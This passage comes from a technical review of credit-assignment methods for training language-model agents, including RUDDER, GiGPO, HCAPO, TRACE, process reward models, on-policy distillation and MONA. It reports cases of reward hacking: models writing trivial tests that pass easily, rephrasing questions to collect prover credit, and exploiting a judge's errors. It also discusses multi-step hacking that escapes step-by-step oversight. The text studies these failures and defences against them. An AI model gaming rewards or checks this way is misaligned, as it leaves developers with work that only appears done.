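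On an 8×8 grid, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with only the final reward and 97.6% of the time with the revised rewards. On a 5×5 grid, they succeeded 99.8% of the time with only the final reward, and a reward function written in one attempt lowered this to 85.3%. In another task, crossing a gap in a field of lava, the success rate was 64% with only the final reward, 38% with the first version of the written reward and 54% with the revised version.

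Training with the revised rewards used up to 50% more episodes, counting the trial runs, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from 2.3% to 97.6%. It is less clear whether the revisions caused the rise. A fixed list of common faults produced much of the gain, and when Wang and colleagues gave the same list and instructions to the models that wrote only one version of the reward, none of their six comparisons showed a reliable benefit from revising.

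Both DoorKey grids require the same three stages, so the number of stages cannot explain why the final reward worked on one and failed on the other. The larger grid takes more moves to cross and has more places to search, so the agent is much less likely to reach the goal by chance within the 3,000 training episodes.

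## Dividing up the final result after the episode

A reward function written in advance may count the wrong things as progress. A learner can instead wait until the episode ends and divide the known result among the moves. This needs no additional evaluator, but the learner has to work out from past episodes which moves affected the result.

### Return decomposition

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network to forecast an episode's result after every move. The credit for a move is the change in the forecast. Take the attempt from the GRPO example in which a coding agent ran the tests, edited the wrong file, undid the edit and then fixed the fault. The forecasts might go like this:

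| Move | Forecast afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | |
| 1. Runs the tests | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 2. Edits the wrong file | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 3. Undoes the edit and finds the fault | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| 4. Fixes the fault, and the tests pass | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| Total | | +0.50 |

GRPO gave every token of this attempt +1, including those of the wrong edit, but here the wrong edit gets a credit of −0.30. The credits add up to the result minus the forecast at the start. RUDDER also distributes the starting forecast, which no move can change, so its credits add up to the final reward of 1.

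Because every episode keeps its original total, the same policies remain optimal no matter how poor the forecasts are. Potential-based shaping has the same guarantee, but it adds bonuses and leaves the final reward in place, whereas RUDDER replaces that reward. When the forecasts are accurate, the credits that follow any move average zero, so the learner can judge the move by its own credit alone. Inaccurate forecasts delay some of the credit, and a learner that ignores later credits can then misjudge the move.

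The credits resemble TD residuals, but the network trains on the results of finished episodes instead of its own later predictions. The effect of a win therefore doesn't have to travel back one position per game. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that RUDDER learned exponentially faster than TD learning and tree search on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari, most of all in games with delayed rewards.

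A network can forecast the result well and still credit the wrong move. After the last edit, the files alone determine whether the tests pass, so a network that uses only the final files would predict every result correctly and give all the credit to the last move. Requiring a forecast after every move makes this less likely, because the network then has to use early evidence too.

Later methods divide the result in other ways. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), one fits a reward to each move so that the rewards add up to the result, the approach Jia and colleagues analysed. Another gives every move an equal share. A third fits the rewards of randomly chosen moves to the whole result, which is easier to compute but less accurate.

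### Hindsight credit

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and look back. They compare how often the learner makes a move in general with how often it had made that move when the episode turned out well. For a pass/fail task, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

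Here $h$ is the probability that the learner made move $a$ in state $s$, given that the episode succeeded. The move helped if the ratio is above 1, hurt if it is below 1, and made no difference if it is exactly 1.

Suppose a coding agent runs the tests first in 40% of its attempts and fixes the bug in half of all attempts. Among the successful attempts, 60% began with the tests. The ratio of these two frequencies is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, so an attempt that begins with the tests succeeds 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of the time. The advantage of running the tests first is the overall success rate multiplied by the ratio minus one, or 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.25. For the blunder that cut White's chance of winning from 55% to 10%, the ratio is 0.10/0.55 = 0.18. If White makes that blunder 5% of the time, it appears in less than 1% of the games that White wins from that position.

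A move that made no difference gets no credit, so it adds no noise to the update. The hindsight ratio also doesn't depend on how long ago the move was. Discounting gives less credit to a key picked up 1,000 moves ago than to one picked up ten moves ago, but the ratio is the same for both if both were equally necessary. In one version of the method, a single episode can also update the values of moves that the learner didn't make.

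$h$ is hard to estimate. A learner that estimates it by counting successful episodes compares the same success rates as before, so it needs just as many episodes. To need fewer, it has to use a network that generalises across similar situations. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question.

### Counterfactual credit

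A more direct way to measure a move's contribution is to replace the move and see how the result changes. Zhang defines this credit as the average difference between the result with the actual move and the result with a replacement, when everything before the move is the same. The credit therefore depends on the replacement. Losing the bishop lowers White's average result by 0.45 compared with an ordinary developing move, but perhaps not at all compared with losing a rook.

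VinePPO's continuations are one way to estimate such differences. Rerunning an agent takes longer, so C3 replaces one turn with a default and has a language model estimate how the episode would have gone. SPRO, a method for written solutions, deletes one step and measures how far the probability of a correct answer falls. Zhang cites a report that SPRO's training was 3.4 times as efficient as GRPO's.

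Replacing one move at a time can give credits that don't add up to the final result when the moves interact. Suppose a fix needs two edits. If either is missing, the tests fail, so each edit gets the full credit of 1 and the total is 2. If either edit would have been enough, removing one changes nothing and both get 0. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by adding the moves in every possible order and averaging each move's contribution. Both edits then get ½ in both cases. But an exact calculation requires the result for every subset of moves, and a 64-turn bug fix has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ of them. A method called SCAR therefore uses a sample.

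### GiGPO: comparing actions at shared states

Researchers have adapted these ideas to language-model agents and usually test them in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, an agent uses text commands to do household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away. In WebShop, it has to search a shop with over a million products for one that fits a description, then buy it.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that compares actions without extra rollouts. GiGPO makes eight attempts at a task and looks for environment states that occur more than once, such as the same page of search results. For each such state, it compares the discounted results that followed each action. It normalises these results in the same way as GRPO rewards to give each step a score, then adds that score to the advantage of the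 whole attempt.

Suppose one agent opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. Another goes to the next page of results and never finds the product. With a discount of 5% per step, the three actions taken from the results page score as follows:

| Action from the results page | Result that followed | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right product | Bought one step later | 0.95 |
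| Open the wrong product | Bought three steps later | 0.86 |
| Go to the next page | Failed | 0 |

GRPO would give the first two actions the same credit because they belong to the same successful attempt. GiGPO ranks them correctly, though their scores differ only because of the discount. The low score for going to the next page is based on a single failed attempt.

In ALFWorld, over 65% of the states recurred, often because an agent went in circles. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. If no state recurs, GiGPO gives the same update as GRPO. A coding agent's files stay the same until the first edit, so early states would match, but attempts would probably share few states after that.

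Two agents can be in the same environment state but have different histories. One may have already opened and rejected the first product on the page, while the other has just arrived. GiGPO compares their choices as if they had faced the same decision.

### HCAPO: asking the model in hindsight

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the hindsight ratio to language models with a method called HCAPO. HCAPO puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and scores each action the model took by the probability the model now assigns to it. This scoring takes one pass over the existing text and about 8% of the training time. HCAPO then divides each score by the episode's average, limits the ratio to a fixed range, and multiplies it by the discounted result. It normalises these values and adds them to the GRPO advantage, leaving out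 negative corrections in successful attempts.

The hindsight ratio divides an action's probability given the outcome by its probability without that knowledge. HCAPO replaces the probability without that knowledge with an average over the other actions in the episode, which can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose that average is 0.6. A routine action with a probability of 0.95 either way has a true ratio of 1, but HCAPO gives it about 1.6. An unusual action whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 when the outcome is known has a true ratio of 3, but HCAPO gives it 0.5. HCAPO's score may therefore partly reward predictable actions instead of decisive ones.

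Tan and colleagues found that the share of redundant actions fell during training. But they defined an action as redundant if it had a low hindsight score, and training directly raises those scores. The length of WebShop episodes is better evidence: about 5.8 steps with HCAPO and 7.8 with GRPO. The discount also favours short episodes, so the hindsight scores may explain only some of the difference.

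### TRACE: progress towards a known answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train agents that answer questions by searching documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far and gives the probability of the correct answer. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability per token of that answer after call $k$, plus a small constant. The credit for the call is

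$$\delta_k = \ln\frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}$$

A call that halves the gap, whether from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1, earns a credit of 0.69, while a reduction from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. Over an episode of $T$ calls, the credits add up to $\ln(d_0/d_T)$, where $d_0$ and $d_T$ are the gaps at the start and end, so an agent gains nothing by repeating searches. In training, TRACE averages the credits of three consecutive calls, giving less weight to later ones, because a search often helps only when the agent opens a page it found. With this averaging, the credits no longer add up exactly to $\ln(d_0/d_T)$. Tao and colleagues then add the credits, with a small weight, to the GRPO advantage.

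In addition to the final result, TRACE uses the text of the correct answer, which contains much more information than a pass or fail. A call that made the correct answer more predictable gets credit even if every attempt at the question fails, whereas GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 35.6% with TRACE and 30.0% with GRPO. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% with TRACE and 36.4% with GRPO. Averaged over four search benchmarks, TRACE beat GRPO by 4.5 percentage points with the smaller model and 5.6 with the larger one. Tao and colleagues trained most versions only once, so small differences mean little. GiGPO scored lower than GRPO on average with both models, possibly because attempts at open-ended searches share too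 few states for its comparisons to help.

The method suits questions with one short answer. A bug can have many correct fixes, so an agent could make good progress without making one particular fix more likely.

### TRCA: credit for steps in failed attempts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, start from the problem that successes are rare early in training. When they sampled attempts from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts had no success to compare the failures with. Yet 72% of the actions in failed attempts did something useful, such as carrying out a valid command.

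TRCA rewards such steps directly. Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task. Each item describes useful information, a completed part of the task, or an invalid action. Each step earns or loses points according to the items it meets, with extra points the first time it meets a useful one. TRCA adds these points to the final reward and then compares steps from similar states, much as GiGPO does.

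TRCA is closer to hand-written rewards than to dividing up a result. Its extra points for new items are differences in a running total, like potential-based bonuses, but the agent keeps them at the end of the episode even if it fails. The guarantee that potential-based bonuses don't change which policies are optimal therefore doesn't apply.

### How large the gains are

Each cell in the table gives the success rate with GRPO and then with the finer method, as reported in the finer method's paper. The models are the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

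| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 72.8 → 86.7 | 77.6 → 90.8 | 56.8 → 65.0 | 66.1 → 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 72.8 → 87.0 | 77.6 → 91.4 | 56.8 → 68.5 | 66.1 → 73.8 |
| TRCA | 77.9 → 92.0 | 83.3 → 94.5 | 71.4 → 78.4 | 75.0 → 83.8 |

The gains on ALFWorld are large, at 11 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues also tried GiGPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which raised its WebShop scores to 67.4% and 75.2%. HCAPO and GiGPO score too closely on ALFWorld to say which is better, and Tan and colleagues took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from the GiGPO paper rather than rerunning those methods.

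The WebShop gains are less certain because GRPO's score differs so much between papers. The smaller model scored 56.8% with GRPO in the GiGPO paper and 71.4% in the TRCA paper. The second score is higher than GiGPO's and HCAPO's, and the same is true for the larger model. The GiGPO and HCAPO scores in the TRCA paper match those in the earlier papers to the decimal, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues probably copied them. Both methods might also have scored higher with the setup used for the stronger GRPO run. Until someone runs all the methods in one setup, the WebShop results don't show how much finer credit adds to a well-tuned GRPO.

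These episodes are also short. ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps, and *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives WebShop's limit as 15. The average bug fix takes 64 turns, more than any ALFWorld episode, and uses over six times as many tokens as a long ALFWorld episode, which uses roughly 20,000. TRACE allowed up to 60 tool calls, which is closer to a bug fix but far from a coding session of 1,000 steps. So the results show that dividing up the final reward can help over tens of moves, but not whether the benefit grows or shrinks over hundreds.

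### Lucky actions

With finer credit, each comparison rests on fewer results. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld state that eight rollouts reached. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded. The other took action B and succeeded, which gives B a 100% success rate based on one attempt.

Ignoring the discount, GiGPO gives each success from this state a credit of about +0.38 and the one failure about −2.65. Action A works six times in seven, but its average credit is −0.05, while B's is +0.38, so the policy moves away from A.

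Such states become more common as the policy improves, because it takes one action most of the time and tries the others only occasionally. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the share of states where one action had several attempts and another might have only one rose from 9% to 28% during training. Most of the resulting error is noise, although they call it a bias. If B is really the worse action, it will usually fail when another group tries it, so the errors largely cancel over many groups, but until they do, they make training unstable.

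Their method, ECPO, makes two corrections. It first moves each action's average result $\bar G_a$ towards the average $\mu$ for the state:

$$\tilde\mu_a = \frac{n_a \bar G_a + 2\mu}{n_a + 2}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of attempts with the action. B's estimate falls from 1.00 to 0.92, while A's hardly changes. ECPO then multiplies the credit by a weight that depends mainly on how much of the variation in results the choice of action explains. Here that is only 2%, because nearly all the variation is among attempts that took the same action.

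| Action | Attempts | Successes | Average credit, GiGPO | Credit, ECPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| B | 1 | 1 | +0.38 | +0.03 |

In this example, the weight is almost entirely responsible for keeping B's credit low. Without it, B's credit would rise to +1.34, because ECPO divides the adjusted estimates by their own spread. In their experiments, Li, Zhou and colleagues also set a minimum weight of 0.5 for some states. Where that minimum applies, a lucky action keeps much more of its credit.

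With the smaller model, ECPO had a success rate of 92.7% on ALFWorld, compared with 87.5% for GiGPO, and 71.9% on WebShop, compared with 64.6%. With the larger model, the gains were 1.1 percentage points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop. Each correction on its own added about two points on ALFWorld.

Adding rollouts also helped, more than the corrections did. GiGPO's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 71.9% with groups of four to 90.6% with groups of ten, while ECPO added four or five points at each group size. Longer episodes would make the problem worse because they contain more states where an action can succeed by luck, and as attempts diverge, there are fewer results to compare at each state.

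### When a comparison measures an effect

More attempts reduce the effect of luck, but the comparison still misleads if the attempts differ in something besides the move. Zhang proves that restoring the state solves this problem. The learner returns to the same state, tries the actual move and a replacement, and continues from each with the same policy and test of success. The average difference between the results is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one move over the other. Random events can differ between the two continuations, which changes the noise but not the effect being estimated.

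Branching from a point within a coding agent's episode means restoring its files and any running programs as well as the text. Even the model's internal state may differ slightly when it rereads a text instead of continuing it, so Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much the results vary when nothing has been changed.

To show that a text log can hide whether an action helped or hurt, Zhang gives a counterexample with one hidden coin flip and two possible actions. In coding terms, suppose a program's cache is stale half the time, and the log doesn't record this. The agent clears the cache exactly when it is stale, and the tests always pass. Two different worlds would produce this log:

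| Cache | Action in the log | Result in the log | World 1, if cleared | World 1, if left alone | World 2, if cleared | World 2, if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Clear | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Fresh | Leave alone | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

In World 1, clearing the cache always works and leaving it alone works half the time, so clearing has an effect of +½. In World 2, leaving it alone always works and clearing works half the time, so the effect is −½. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no amount of such data would be enough to distinguish them.

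The example requires the agent to act on something that is missing from the log. In ordinary training, a language model chooses its action from its transcript and a random draw. If the log contains the whole transcript, a hidden fact about the environment can influence the choice only through what the model has read. Comparing attempts that have the same transcript but different actions is then fair, though long transcripts almost never match. The comparison is more likely to be unfair when a method matches attempts on less than the transcript. GiGPO groups agents by the page they are on and ignores what they saw earlier, even though that may affect both the choice and the result.

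HCAPO and C3 use a language model's judgment to score actions instead of rerunning the environment. Zhang points out that knowing an attempt succeeded isn't enough to tell whether an action caused the success or the agent was lucky. These scores can still be useful for training, but they are only the model's estimates until someone checks them against restored states.

### What the survey counted

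Zhang screened 92 papers and included 69. Of these, 56 present methods for dividing credit: 21 for reasoning, 31 for agents or for both reasoning and agents, and 4 for groups of agents. The other 13 present related methods, such as ways to shape rewards or improve exploration.

Two researchers then independently read 42 of the 56 papers in full and recorded which difficulties each method tries to address. They agreed on 223 of 252 judgments. They counted 32 methods that try to address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps, 19 for limits on replaying an episode, and only 10 for hidden information of the kind in the cache example. The 42 papers were not a random sample, so the shares may not hold for the whole field.

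Zhang also audited how these papers report their evidence, including whether they compare methods with equal computing budgets, measure uncertainty and explain how they replayed episodes. The survey doesn't rank the methods, because results from different setups aren't comparable. Even with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, GRPO succeeded 52.6% of the time in the ECPO paper, 56.8% in the GiGPO paper and 71.4% in the TRCA paper. That 19-point range is wider than any gain over GRPO in the table above.

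## Scoring steps with a trained judge or a teacher model

A learner that divides up a final result can easily mistake a lucky step for a decisive one, because it has no other information. A developer can add knowledge from outside the episode by training a second model to recognise good steps. This model, called a process reward model, scores every step of an attempt, while an outcome reward model gives the whole attempt a single score. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), developers usually train process reward models as classifiers that separate correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones.

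### Step labels from people

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared training on final answers alone with training on step labels, using the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Both gave about as many right answers, and training on final answers needed less labelling. But a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and only step labels, or a reward model that imitated them, made this rare. Their best system cut final-answer errors from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, it cut the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

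Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for which people labelled 800,000 steps in solutions to harder competition problems. A model wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and a judge picked one. The judge trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a judge trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues did not use the judge's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result shows that step labels make a better judge, but not that its scores are a better training signal.

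### Step labels from sampled continuations

Labeling steps by hand is slow, and advanced work requires experts. *Math-Shepherd*, from 2024, instead labels each step by sampling continuations from it, as VinePPO does. If three of eight continuations succeed, the step can get a score of 3/8, or count as good because at least one succeeded. *Math-Shepherd* uses the continuations once to train a judge, which can then score new steps without sampling, whereas VinePPO samples continuations throughout training.

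Reinforcement learning with this judge raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%. Much of that gain may have come from reinforcement learning itself rather than from the step scores. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Rewarding Progress* that judges with automatic labels had until then improved on outcome reward models by only 1% to 2%.

Labelling long episodes also requires generating a lot of text. Each 64-turn bug fix takes about 38 million tokens to label, so 1,000 attempts would take 38 billion. Setlur and colleagues found that with a small sampling budget it is better to label many different steps with few continuations each, and that more continuations per step help only with a larger budget.

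### Correctness or progress

Human labels record whether a step is correct, while labels from continuations estimate how likely the solution is to succeed from there. Setlur and colleagues argue that a step score should measure neither. A step that restates the question is correct but achieves nothing, and the chance of success depends mostly on what came before the step.

Suppose a search can keep only one of two partial solutions. The next step in the first lowers its chance of success from 60% to 55%, and the next step in the second raises its chance from 20% to 40%. If the search ranks steps by the chance of success after each one, it keeps the step that made success less likely. Setlur and colleagues therefore score each step by its progress, which is how much it changes the chance of success. This change, called the advantage, is −0.05 for the first step and +0.20 for the second.

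Progress depends only on the final answer, so a wrong argument that tends to end in the right number earns credit. A developer who needs sound reasoning as well as right answers, for example in a tutoring system, can still use labels that mark whether each step is correct.

### Why advantages are safe step rewards

Besides their main theorem, which compares outcome and process supervision, Jia and colleagues prove that a learner can use any policy's advantages as step rewards without changing which policy is best. Using Q-values, the expected returns after each action, can change which policy is best. They give an example with two moves, which translates into coding as follows.

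Suppose an agent can fix a bug properly or write a workaround, and can then finish the job well or badly. The proper fix is worth 1 if finished well and 0 if finished badly. The workaround is worth ⅔ if finished well and ½ if finished badly. The step scores come from a poor programmer who would choose the proper fix, but who finishes every job badly. Under this programmer's policy, the Q-value is therefore 0 for starting the proper fix and ½ for starting the workaround.

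| Plan, finished well | True result | Q-values of the two moves | Total | Advantages of the two moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper fix | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Workaround | ⅔ | ½ and ⅔ | 1⅙ | ½ and ⅙ | ⅔ |

An agent rewarded with Q-values learns to write workarounds because a workaround's safety counts twice, once when the agent chooses it and again in the value of the last move. Advantages avoid this double counting because each one subtracts the value the agent had already secured. The advantages add up to the true results here because the poor programmer's own return is 0. In general, the totals differ by that return, which is the same for every plan. The bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell cancel for the same reason.

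A real judge only estimates advantages, and the theorem allows for this. If its typical error is $e$ and the data have a coverage coefficient of $C$, the policy that looks best to the judge can fall short of the true best by at most

$$2T\sqrt{C}\,e$$

The bound grows with the number of moves. For a 64-turn bug fix, a typical error of 0.01 gives a bound of at least 1.28, which guarantees nothing when passing and failing differ by 1. This is a worst case, and errors will often partly cancel, but a judge must still be more accurate in a long episode than in a short one for the same guarantee.

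### Who should finish the solution

A safe reward may still be useless. Setlur and colleagues point out that adding the learner's own advantages to the final reward changes only the size of the average update, not its direction. VinePPO still benefits from the learner's own advantages because it uses them to reduce noise. To change the direction of the average update, progress has to be measured with a different policy from the learner. Setlur and colleagues call the policy that finishes the solutions the prover.

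A prover gives every step a score near zero if it nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. A simple way to make a stronger prover is to give the learner $K$ attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. For example, if one step leaves the learner with a 10% chance of success and another leaves it with 20%, the prover's chances are $1-0.9^K$ and $1-0.8^K$.

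| Attempts | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

When a small model searched over solutions, provers with four attempts did best, ahead of those with two or 32. The prover can be weaker than the learner. When Setlur and colleagues trained models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics, the original 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both. Training with progress scores plus the final reward produced models over 7% more accurate than training with an outcome reward model did, and needed about a sixth as many samples. The trained models also solved problems that the untrained model had failed in 256 attempts, probably because a good step earned credit even in a failed solution.

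A model rewarded with the Q-values of a strong prover learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. The prover could succeed from any rephrasing, so each one earned a high score.

### How trained judges fail

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and dropped them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a given step is correct. Automatic labels were unsatisfactory, and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. They also concluded that a model trained against a learned judge will inevitably exploit the judge's errors, so the judge needs repeated retraining. They still considered such judges useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

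It makes sense that ranking is safer than training, because ranking can only pick a bad solution that the model happened to write, while each training update makes the model more likely to write solutions that the judge overrates.

Cheng and colleagues blamed the way learners add up the scores. Their 2025 paper *Stop Summation* introduced PURE, which values a chain of reasoning by its worst remaining step instead of the sum of its steps. Suppose a judge gives each sound step 0.9 and each faulty one 0.1:

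| Solution | Sum | Worst step |
|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Seven sound steps and one faulty one | 6.4 | 0.1 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding and hides the error. In the experiments, training on sums collapsed almost immediately, while training on the worst step's score matched the performance of training on verified final answers with about 30% as many training steps. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the data further reduced exploitation of the step scores and produced the best model.

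Scoring an episode by its worst step makes sense for a proof, where one false line ruins the rest. It suits a coding agent less well, because an agent that edits the wrong file, notices, undoes the edit and fixes the bug would score as badly as one that never noticed. True advantages avoid this problem because a repair regains what the mistake lost, and they give no credit for padding an episode with unnecessary steps. But a learned judge only approximates true advantages, and a model can accumulate reward from the judge's small errors over many steps.

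In late 2025 and 2026, trained step judges were still not dependable in reinforcement learning for language models. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes training with process supervision as generally difficult, and the run with step scores in Gernitis's 2026 experiment eventually collapsed. Several newer methods avoid a separate judge and take their scores from a language model's probabilities.

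### A teacher's probability for every token

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In the older form of distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner reaches. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, nothing in the training text shows how to recover, and the problem gets worse as the student's output gets longer.

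In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher grades each token, as a chess program might mark every move of a beginner's game from "blunder" to "brilliant". The advantage of a token is

$$\hat A_t = \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 50%. The advantage is −2.3 if the teacher gives it 5%, and +0.18 if the teacher gives it 60%. The teacher only has to read the text once, and the student doesn't have to finish writing it, because no token's score depends on the final result.

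Thinking Machines Lab shows a teacher model's grades for a student model's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong lines of thought. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it was predictable from what the student had already written.

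On-policy distillation is much faster than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 developers, who used 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to raise a small model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours. In a more direct test, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps. Because distillation also used shorter texts and smaller batches, it needed 50 to 100 times less computation overall.

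That figure leaves out the 70 steps of reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. The strategies that distillation passed on were found during those steps. The test therefore shows how much faster a model learns once the credit assignment problem has been solved, but it doesn't show that dense scores could have found those strategies without reinforcement learning.

### A model that teaches itself

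A stronger teacher may not exist. Even when one does, developers often can't access its probabilities, according to *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026). Several methods from 2026 therefore use one model as both student and teacher, and give the teacher extra information. In *DemoPSD* (2026), for example, the student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees the answer or a verified solution. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) lists test cases and compiler errors as other feedback the teacher can use.

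Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. The model attempts a problem and receives feedback $f$, such as a report that line 73 divided by zero. It then rereads its own attempt with the feedback in the prompt, and each token gets the advantage

$$\hat A_t = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, f)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

In one example, the model wrote a function to list the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was that the list should leave out $n$. When the model reread its code with this feedback, the probabilities it assigned to it fell at the mistake and hardly changed elsewhere, although nobody had shown the model a correct solution.

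SDPO's score is the logarithm of the hindsight ratio from Harutyunyan and colleagues, with the model's own estimate in place of a count of past episodes. Unlike HCAPO, SDPO divides by the token's original probability, so a token that was always likely gets a score near zero. But the estimate can be wrong if the prompt contains one correct solution, because the model may give a low score to an attempt that was heading for a different correct solution.

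On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was the score, and they showed the teacher a successful attempt from the same group. SDPO averaged 70.2% on these tasks, against 66.6% for GRPO. About two-thirds of that difference came from one of the ten comparisons, chemistry with one of the two models, and GRPO did better on biology with both models.

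SDPO can also learn before its first success, because the error messages from failed attempts are informative. On programming problems where 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution, it found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

These were all single responses. *GEAR* (2026) applies the idea to agents more cautiously, keeping the advantage from the final result and using the teacher's disagreement only to decide how heavily each token counts.

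### What the teacher must already know

A separate teacher must be able to do the task and to judge it from the positions the student reaches. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that even a higher-scoring teacher must offer abilities the student hasn't already met in training, and must have a way of thinking compatible with the student's. If the student never writes the tokens that a good solution needs, the teacher can't reward them, so Thinking Machines Lab first trained the student on worked examples.

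These requirements are easy to meet in chess, where a program can grade any position, and for bugs that a larger model can already fix. An open research problem may have no such teacher. Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 were all trained with on-policy distillation, but a frontier lab can't use it to surpass its own best model.

A self-teacher only has to identify how the feedback applies to its own output, and doesn't need to have the answer already. This still takes ability, and Hübotter and colleagues found that the gains from SDPO grew with model size.

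A separate teacher's probabilities may become less informative as the student writes more, because the student can stray further from anything the teacher would have written. A blog post, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), summarises a paper that found the usual token-by-token score surprisingly brittle over long horizons. This score is the densest signal available, but it may be unreliable in long episodes, where a learner most needs help.

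### Approving single steps

Step scores may also make a system safer, but only if the developer restricts how the learner uses them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an early action that looks harmless sets up an undeserved reward later. A person who checks the steps one at a time might never notice the hacking.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it gives early actions credit for later rewards. Under MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), each action instead earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer considers promising. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

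In one experiment, a language model read a programming problem, wrote test cases for it, and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code was much better. The results held over ten runs of each method.

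Keeping the reward for the code from influencing how the model wrote the tests prevented the hacking. More frequent rewards did not prevent it, since the ordinary learner in this experiment also had a reward at each step.

MONA's approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action, or the hack can return through it. This rules out the labels from sampled continuations described above, because if easy tests lead to high rewards, the continuations will make writing easy tests look like progress. On-policy distillation resembles MONA, since Thinking Machines Lab also ignores later rewards when it scores a token. But a teacher that learned a hack during its own training would pass it on to the student.

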